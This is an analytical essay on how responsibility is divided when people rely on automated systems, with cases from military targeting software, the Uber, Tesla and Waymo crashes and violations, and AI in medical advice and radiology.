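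By mid-November, after the elections, neither the report nor any disciplinary action had become public. Congress came closest to holding anyone responsible when members tried to impeach Hegseth. The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026) notes that the resolution cited the cuts to civilian-harm staff before the strike, among many other complaints about his conduct. On 10 November, the House voted 211 to 204 to send it to a committee, which effectively killed it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. Democrats could try again after they take control of Congress in January.

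### A directive written for weapons

The Pentagon's best-known policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve most new weapons of this kind before development begins and again before the forces receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that a person has selected, and do not need this approval. They include systems that find possible targets, point them out to an operator or rank them.

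Maven also suggests and ranks targets, but it is planning software rather than a weapon system, so on an ordinary reading the directive does not cover it. The two Tomahawks were weapons, but people had chosen where they would go.

Even if the directive did cover Maven, Centcom could say it had complied, because humans approved the strike. Some of the directive's lesser-known provisions would have helped more. They require realistic testing, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and training in what the system can and cannot do. Anyone applying them to Maven would have had to find out what Centcom's staff thought Maven checked.

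### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza raises some of the same problems, although the reported errors there began differently. In 2024 the magazine *+972* published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender. They said it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000. The army had reportedly found that about one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong, but let staff adopt its lists with little checking. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. A separate system, Gospel, recommends buildings to attack.

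The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its analysts must independently check that each target is lawful.

If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender itself produced the doubtful judgments by inferring from patterns in the data that people were militants. At Minab, the file that staff entered in Maven already contained the mistaken judgment. Testing how often Lavender misidentified people would reveal much of the danger in Gaza, but a similar test of Maven could have missed the danger at Minab if the testers assumed its input records were correct.

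### What each group could have done

The analyst who wrote the 2019 note has the best defence of anyone involved, having noticed the change and recorded it. It would have been better to press for a correction to MIDB as well, but it is not publicly known whether the analyst had the authority to make one, or even knew that the note would go no further. The people who later reviewed the same building and left the record unchanged are harder to excuse, depending on which images they had. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both MIDB and MARS, bears more responsibility than any of them. Auditors had warned about the database in 2020, and an agency that knows its systems are unconnected has to assign someone to transfer corrections between them.

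Targeting staff probably did not know that the record they used was wrong. They deserve some blame if they saw the age of the intelligence and assumed that Maven would account for it. But they had less chance to notice anything odd because hours of work were compressed into minutes, on a schedule they did not set. Punishing a junior targeting officer while the report stayed secret would make that officer a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for years of decisions about databases, training and staffing.

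The case against senior commanders is stronger if CNN's sources are right. They would not have known that the building was a school, but would have known that its file was old and needed checking. Like Wilhelm List, they had an inadequate report and could have demanded a better one, because Centcom could order a new look at Minab. Scharf and Bazzy's proposal to treat software as a subordinate would add little here, since American doctrine already makes commanders responsible for the decision to strike.

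The North Korean effort suggests that the commanders could not refresh more than 1,000 files before the war began, which is their best defense. But they could have postponed strikes on fixed sites with outdated files until someone had looked at a recent image, and accepted a somewhat smaller opening assault.

Political leaders knew less about individual targets than the targeting staff did, but they had more control over the conditions in which staff worked. The administration demanded the overwhelming assault and chose when the war would begin, so it largely set everyone else's deadline. Speed had a military purpose, because planners hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But a rushed campaign needs more people looking for mistakes, which makes cutting the civilian-harm teams harder to justify. Hegseth did not need to know about the Minab school to foresee that mistakes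 might be missed, much as Skyguide's managers did not need to know about the two aircraft to foresee the risk there. Nobody knows whether a larger team would have reviewed this site, so it is hard to prove that the cuts caused these deaths. Leaders in earlier administrations also share responsibility for a database that the Pentagon had failed to replace for years.

By keeping a school beside a Guard base, Iran exposed the children to some danger even from a well-aimed attack on the base. This does not excuse the attackers for failing to recognise the school. Amnesty International called the American strike unlawful, but also urged the Iranian authorities to move civilians away from military installations where feasible.

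The claim against Palantir is the hardest to judge without the contract and the training materials. If Maven processed the records as specified and the company never suggested that Maven checked their age, Palantir has a good defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court set out when a military supplier is protected from claims over a defective design. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the supplier must have warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

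By that standard, much would depend on whether Palantir knew that Centcom's staff were counting on Maven to catch old intelligence. Some former senior military officials now work for Palantir inside Centcom's headquarters in Tampa, keeping the software running. They were well placed to notice the misunderstanding, but nothing published so far shows that they did.

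## Driver assistance and robotaxis: the driver, the manufacturer and the remote assistant

Drivers can rely on software for a check it does not perform, as some of the targeting staff did with Maven. In a driverless taxi, the software decides when to move and a person in a distant office advises it, which reverses the usual roles.

### What Uber's software detected in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

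The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
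| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other" again, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path; a one-second pause in braking begins, with no alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
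| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The software disengages | Starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at about 39 mph | Has not yet braked |

The radar detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking towards the car's lane. It was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people do this, because it trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators they met them routinely.

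Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. In an emergency, the software held off braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to soften the impact.

The Volvo's own emergency braking was off, as it always was when Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

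### Whether Vasquez could have stopped the car

Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by looking up. The camera inside the car showed her looking down 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed that she had not. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that she was reading a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another. If that is true and Uber expected drivers to read messages on the road, Uber would bear some responsibility, but Vasquez would still have been looking away.

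The driver had more than an instant to respond, although *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 44 mph in about 70 feet. Even a driver who took three seconds to react would have needed about 265 feet in total, and the car was 350 feet from Herzberg when its radar first detected her. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

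The calculation is a little unfair to a safety driver, who first has to decide whether the software is about to brake. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent. The tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, so Vasquez would probably have had to guess whether the software had recognised a person. That would have left her less time, but she would still have had a good chance of stopping if she had been watching.

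### Why prosecutors charged the driver and not Uber

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers, and a failure to address *automation complacency*, the loss of attention that sets in when people monitor a machine that usually works. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

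Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two to one, partly so that it could run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the drivers but seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its checks identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones, so Uber knew this happened and still left drivers alone in the cars. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

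Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest because they had worked with Uber before, so they sent the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County attorney, replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain this decision.

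Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the Maricopa County Superior Court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (*Sentencing Order*, 2023). The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash eventually inevitable by leaving her without a second employee. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

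Polk gave no reasons, so any explanation for the difference is partly a guess. Prosecutors could build much of the case against Vasquez from a video and her streaming records. A case against Uber would have had to show that its decisions about software, staffing and supervision together amounted to a crime. Polk's letter also covered only the corporation, whereas the Swiss prosecutors after Überlingen charged individual managers for what they knew about the night shifts.

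Vasquez had working brakes and could have seen Herzberg, so she is not simply a moral crumple zone. But Uber designed its system assuming that a lone driver would stay alert for hours, and it had evidence that some did not. Her conviction seems fair, but it's hard to see why no one at Uber had to answer in court for that assumption.

### Benavides v. Tesla: dividing fault by percentage

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami compared a driver's fault with Tesla's. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend,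 Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School (2025). The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that this comprised $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled with both.

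The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. This brought Tesla's total to $243 million. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury's instructions defined gross negligence as conduct careless enough to show conscious disregard for other people's lives, safety or rights. The percentages of fault applied only to the compensation, so Tesla owed almost twice the plaintiffs' total losses even though it was one-third at fault.

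The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was and that the car was defective. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that they said it should have had:

- *geofencing*, which would have prevented McGee from using Autopilot where he crashed
- a camera system to make sure that he was watching the road
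- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

Tesla blamed McGee entirely. It told Fortune (2025) that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that the plaintiffs could not name any car from 2019 that would have prevented the crash. It argues that manufacturers need not warn people about the obvious danger of driving without looking. It also says that a car that brakes for objects beside the road could stop for hazards that don't exist and get hit from behind.

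Tesla's best fact is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which suggests that he, not Autopilot, was controlling the speed. This is a weaker answer to the geofencing argument, because McGee might not have thought it safe to look for his phone if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road. Much therefore depends on what he believed Autopilot would do and where that belief came from. The same problem arises with Maven, but in McGee's case a jury heard evidence about what Tesla had told its customers.

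It probably also mattered that the victims, Benavides Leon and Angulo, were bystanders who had not chosen to trust the software. By contrast, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which a driver who had been drinking sued Tesla and lost.

According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, an independent researcher recovered it, and in October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations. A manufacturer usually holds the records that show what its car detected, so an injured person without an expert may be unable to prove that the manufacturer was even partly at fault.

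Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the "net compensatory damages". The limit would be about $128 million if that phrase means Tesla's share, but the current punitive award would be well within the limit if it means the full $129 million in losses.

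The plaintiffs defended the verdict in September (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate it (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026), so the 33 per cent is not yet final.

### How a robotaxi gets advice

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driving seat. When its software cannot resolve a situation, it can contact a *remote assistant*, a person elsewhere who gives the car information or advice but does not steer it. Waymo described the process in 2024:

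1. The software sends the assistant a question about something on the road.
2. The assistant looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional model of what its sensors have detected.
3. The assistant answers the question or proposes a path.
4. The software combines this with its own data and decides what to do.

Waymo said that its software remains in control of the car throughout and does not rely solely on the remote assistant's answer, which implies that the car may disregard that answer. In February 2026 its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that the assistants provide guidance and do not drive the cars remotely, and that some work in the Philippines.

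Remote assistants do more than answer questions. After a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a pupil in Santa Monica, California, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, phoned the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### The wrong answer in Austin

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation of Waymo. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* cites a media report of a Waymo car passing a bus in Atlanta that September. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Officials in Austin later reported that Waymo cars had broken this law at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In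 December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update.

The following month, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out.

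The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo software sent a remote assistant in Novi the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, the assistant replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

The software had stopped correctly, and the car broke the law only after a human advised it. Waymo says the software can overrule an assistant, but it did not do so here. This is a weakness in the arrangement, because the software requests help when it is uncertain, which is when it has the least basis for rejecting the reply. Without knowing how the software weighs an assistant's answer, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether it could have rejected this one.

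The NTSB has not said what the assistant could see. If the video clearly showed the flashing lights and the stop arms, the assistant made a bad mistake. If the picture was blurred, or a passing car blocked the view, much of the fault would lie with the people who designed the video link and decided how assistants should answer when they cannot see. The assistant may also have thought the signals were off because four cars had already driven past.

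The wording of the question may have contributed. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" did not show which part was false. Separate questions would have made the answer easier to check against the car's own sensors. A remote assistant needs to be able to reply "I can't tell", and the car should then stay where it is.

Waymo could adopt a safer rule that keeps the car stopped whenever either the software or the assistant detects an active signal on the bus. Waiting for a bus that has finished loading would only delay the car by a few seconds and annoy the drivers behind it, while passing one that is still loading could kill a child. Like the TCAS rule, this rule would settle in advance which instruction takes precedence, but it would favour the more cautious one whatever its source.

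Under a 2017 Texas law, the owner of an automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator when police assess whether it obeyed traffic rules. That makes Waymo responsible for the violation, rather than the assistant in Michigan. This seems right, since Waymo chose the question, the video link and how much weight the software gives the answer. It also knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. The assistant could still face discipline at work for a careless reply.

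The violations continued after the recall. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The trade publication School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote assistants.

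### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which applies in Great Britain, assigns responsibility for a self-driving vehicle before anything goes wrong, dividing it among the parties in the table. The law firms Shoosmiths and Slaughter and May summarise their roles.

| Party | Who it is | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who is in a position to take the controls while it drives itself | Generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives, but must take over when it properly demands this |
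| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the manufacturer or developer | The way the vehicle drives, and whether it continues to meet the legal test for self-driving |
| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | The company that runs vehicles needing nobody inside to take control | Overseeing the vehicles, including knowing where they are and keeping them maintained and insured |

A user-in-charge who ignores a demand to take over loses the immunity and becomes liable as a driver once the time allowed runs out. The immunity also does not cover using a vehicle in a dangerous state.

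The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. A vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it so they can intervene immediately, and both were supposed to monitor their vehicles. But according to Carrilho's *UK Automated Vehicles Act*, the Act also makes it an offence to market driver assistance misleadingly as self-driving. A jury considered the plaintiffs' complaint about Autopilot's marketing six years after the crash, whereas this offence addresses such marketing before a crash happens.

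Most of this is not yet in effect. In 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. In September 2026, Carrilho wrote that full implementation was still expected.

The Act has no specific rule for a remote assistant who gives a wrong answer. Suppose a driverless taxi in Leeds stops for a school crossing patrol. A parked van blocks the camera's view of the children, the assistant replies that the crossing is clear, and the taxi hits a child. The assistant is not a user-in-charge, because a user-in-charge must be in the vehicle. They are probably not a driver either, because they only answered a question. Ordinary criminal law could still apply if the assistant was grossly careless.

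The authorised company is responsible for how the taxi drove, which should include how its software used the assistant's reply. If a different company runs the service and employs the assistant, the two could blame each other. The authorised company could say that its software relied on a false answer, and the operator could say that its employee answered correctly based on an inadequate picture. This dispute would not arise if one company held both roles, as Waymo might.

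The child's family should not have to wait for the answer, because under a 2018 Act the vehicle's insurer pays for an accident the vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. According to CMS, in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can also issue notices to a company when it breaches a requirement and road users suffer loss, damage or even "annoyance".

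So the Act probably covers the harm from a wrong answer but leaves open how the developer and the operator should share the cost. Regulations under the Act could make that easier to decide by requiring companies to keep the assistant's video with each question and answer. An investigator could then see whether the children were visible on the assistant's screen.

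## Medical advice from AI and from doctors at a distance

A doctor who advises by telephone cannot see the patient and depends on what the caller mentions. In 2019 the Minnesota Supreme Court considered whether such a doctor can owe a duty of care to a patient he has never met. When the advice comes from software, an injured patient has to seek compensation from the doctor, the hospital or the company that supplied the software, because software cannot owe a duty of care.

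### A ten-minute call in Hibbing

According to the Minnesota Supreme Court's opinion in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), Susan Warren, 54, went to a clinic in Hibbing, Minnesota, on 8 August 2014 with abdominal pain, fever and chills. Sherry Simon, a nurse practitioner qualified to diagnose and treat patients, found an unusually high white blood cell count. She concluded that Warren had an infection and needed to be in hospital.

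The clinic's owner, Essentia, had no hospital in the town, so Simon phoned one owned by another health system, Fairview. Fairview assigned her call at random to Richard Dinter, a *hospitalist* (a doctor who treats patients in hospital and helps decide whom to admit). Simon and Dinter later disagreed about most of what they had said on the call.

| | Simon's account | Dinter's account |
|---|---|---|
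| What she told him | The symptoms and the abnormal test results | Only some of the test results |
| When they spoke | After the urine results arrived in the early afternoon | Late morning or noon, with no mention of urine results |
| What she asked | That he admit Warren | Whether Warren should be admitted |
| What he said about admission | Warren did not need it | "To what end?" |

They agreed that he had attributed the results to diabetes and told her to treat it and see Warren again on Monday. Simon still thought that Warren belonged in hospital. She asked Jan Baldwin, a doctor at her own clinic, who agreed that diabetes could explain the white cell count. Simon then sent Warren home with medication for diabetes and pain. Three days later Warren's son found her dead. She had died of sepsis from an untreated staph infection.

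Dinter lacked some facts even by Simon's account. She acknowledged that she had probably not mentioned Warren's bloated abdomen, and she never told him she was thinking of ordering a chest X-ray. He had no copies of the records and apparently could not open them. But he could have asked more questions, and either of them could have suggested the emergency department, which Baldwin said was always an option.

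### What the court decided and what it left to a jury

Warren's son settled with Essentia and sued Dinter and Dinter's employer, Fairview. Two lower courts ruled against the son because Dinter had never had a doctor-patient relationship with Warren. The Supreme Court reversed, with two justices dissenting. It held that a doctor can owe a duty of care to someone who is not his patient if he should foresee that the person will rely on his decision and be harmed if he makes it carelessly. The majority relied partly on a 1919 Minnesota case in which a doctor wrongly told a couple that their daughter's scarlet fever was no longer contagious. That doctor owed the couple a duty although they were not his patients.

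The ruling covers only hospitalists who decide whether to admit a patient. According to Simon, Dinter controlled access to the only hospital in the area, and she had called him under Fairview's admission procedure. The court declined to rule on *curbside consultations*, in which one doctor informally asks another for an opinion.

The court did not decide whether Dinter had been negligent. The case had not yet reached trial, so the judges had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Warren's son. They left it to a jury to decide what the two clinicians had said to each other, whether the harm was foreseeable, whether Dinter had met the standard expected of a hospitalist, and whether admitting Warren to hospital would have saved her. The two sides' medical experts disagreed about Dinter's conduct and Warren's chances of survival.

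The dissenting justices thought that Dinter could not have foreseen that Simon, a professional who had examined the patient, would give up on getting the patient admitted another way. They also feared that doctors would stop taking such calls, and that the rule would most deter good advice, which people are most likely to rely on. Insurance Journal's *Minnesota Supreme Court Malpractice Ruling Has Doctors Concerned* (2019) described "angst" in the state's medical and legal communities. Miller (2020), in *Torts*, warned that the court's broad test could end curbside consultations.

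The majority has the better argument about Dinter. If Simon's account is right, Dinter made a decision that only a hospitalist could make, and his limited information is relevant to whether he took enough care rather than whether he had to take care. The majority also noted that one doctor's breach does not excuse another doctor's earlier breach, much as the Swiss judge told Skyguide's managers. But the dissent's worry about informal advice is reasonable, since a test based on foreseeable reliance could easily cover it. Many states still require a doctor-patient relationship. In Georgia, an appeal court found no such relationship when a hospitalist discussed a patient with the treating doctors and refused to admit the patient.

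### The standard of care and the learned-intermediary rule

A doctor who uses AI to treat a patient already owes that patient a duty of care, so a malpractice case usually depends on whether she met the *standard of care*, which is what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances with the knowledge and resources available. In the US, a jury normally decides whether she met it after hearing experts hired by each side.

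Following a program's advice is therefore not a defence in itself, and rejecting correct advice is not automatically negligent. The legal scholar Nicholson Price and colleagues predicted that this standard would discourage doctors from using AI for unusual, personalised treatments. If a program recommends twice the normal dose and the patient is harmed, a doctor who gave the normal dose looks safer in court than one who followed the program.

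The company that supplied the program has a partial defence under the *learned-intermediary rule*, which most states apply to prescription drugs and medical devices. Under this rule, a manufacturer satisfies its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risk. Suppose a company tells radiologists that it never tested its program on people with metal implants, and a radiologist relies on it for such a patient anyway. The patient will struggle to sue the company for failing to warn, but could still claim that the program was badly designed. How the rule applies to AI is less clear, partly because courts disagree about whether software is a product.

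The rule assumes that the warning reaches the doctor, but a hospital's purchasing department may receive the manual while the radiologist sees only a coloured box on a scan. The rule also assumes that the doctor can judge when the warning matters, which is difficult if she cannot tell how the program reached its answer.

Simon was also an intermediary between Dinter and the patient, but the court did not excuse him on the ground that she could have used her own judgment. A software company can more easily defend itself by pointing to the doctor who used its program, although the company may have advised on thousands of patients and may know much more about the program's errors than any of their doctors.

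### Advice a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device and leaves the rest alone. Under a 2016 law, software for health professionals is exempt if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
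3. It supports the professional's judgment and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

A program that reads X-rays is always a medical device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

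Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its advice. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that automation bias increases when there is no time to consider other information. Their examples of devices include software that raises an alarm for sepsis, the condition that killed Warren. However, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

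The FDA also recommends that exempt software alert the clinician to missing, corrupted or unexpected data. A program in Dinter's position could have displayed "no urine result", whereas he depended on Simon to mention it. Such alerts help only with information the designers thought to ask for. The software would not have flagged the contractors' permit at the reservoir as missing, because it wasn't designed to check for one.

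The FDA's guidance is not binding and does not decide who is liable for a mistake. But it makes a doctor's position harder to defend when she uses exempt software. The FDA exempts the software on the basis that she can check its reasoning, so a patient's lawyer can ask why she didn't check it.

### What the patient's history adds

Doctors' best reason for rejecting AI advice is that they know something the software does not. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much such knowledge is worth. They recruited 227 professional radiologists through companies that read scans remotely, and asked them to assess chest X-rays from past cases under four conditions:

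| | No patient history | Patient history |
|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | X-ray only | X-ray and history |
| AI prediction | X-ray and AI | X-ray, history and AI |

The history contained the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, the patient's vital signs, and laboratory results. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays but had none of this information. It estimated the probability of each of several conditions. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the combined judgment of five experienced chest radiologists.

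In one version of the experiment, each radiologist saw each patient only once. In another, they assessed the same patients under all four conditions, which let the researchers see how the AI's answer changed a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray. At least two weeks passed between repetitions to make the radiologists less likely to remember the patients.

Patient history improved the radiologists' assessments. The AI's predictions did not improve them on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Confident predictions improved assessments, while uncertain ones made them worse. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made the assessments of confident radiologists worse.

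Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists moved towards the AI's answer, but not far enough. The researchers call this *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias. The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. If a fold of skin casts a shadow that both a radiologist and the AI mistake for fluid in the lung, the AI's agreement makes her more certain, even though both readings rest on the same shadow. The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, it is better to give most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

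The result about patient history matters more for the question of responsibility. A hospital that buys an AI system but doesn't give its radiologists the patient's notes is withholding the information that helped radiologists in this experiment. If a radiologist then misses something that the notes would have made obvious, much of the fault is the hospital's.

The evidence is limited because the radiologists were not treating real patients and could not be sued, and the AI came from a 2019 paper. A program that could also read the notes might need a radiologist's context less. A later analysis of the same data, *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), leaves out the experimental conditions that included patient history, on the grounds that using them might add cost. That is understandable in a study of how to combine people and AI, but a hospital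 that left out patient history to avoid the cost would lose the benefit of that history.

Radiologists in ordinary practice seem to reject AI findings less often as they get used to the technology. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans in a hospital system that introduced a program to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI reported at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. Patient mortality did not change.

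The fall could mean that the radiologists learned when to trust the AI, or that they began to check it less carefully. They were probably wrong in some of their disagreements with it. Where they diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, both they and the AI found no clot in 54 per cent of follow-up scans done within 30 days. But treatment can dissolve a clot in that time, so not all of these diagnoses were false.

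### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Fear of a lawsuit could also make doctors less willing to disagree with AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), the first major experiment on this, gave a representative sample of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a doctor used AI and the patient was harmed. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard treatment, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants thought better of a doctor who accepted a standard recommendation than of one who rejected it. When the recommendation was nonstandard, accepting or rejecting it made little difference to their judgment. This went against Price's prediction that doctors would be safer if they kept to standard care.

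*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with data from 2023 and 2024, analysing answers from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' answers matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries. In the story, a woman with ovarian cancer gets worse after chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision as her doctor.

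| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

US adults rated a doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. So even a doctor who kept to standard care lost some support by disagreeing with the AI. In the German samples, this effect was clear only for the standard dose among the general public and only for the nonstandard dose among doctors.

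Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from using AI. That seems right, but their results also suggest that it may discourage them from disagreeing with it. The effect is modest. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to think all four decisions were defensible. The researchers also excluded over 40 per cent of the lay participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks.

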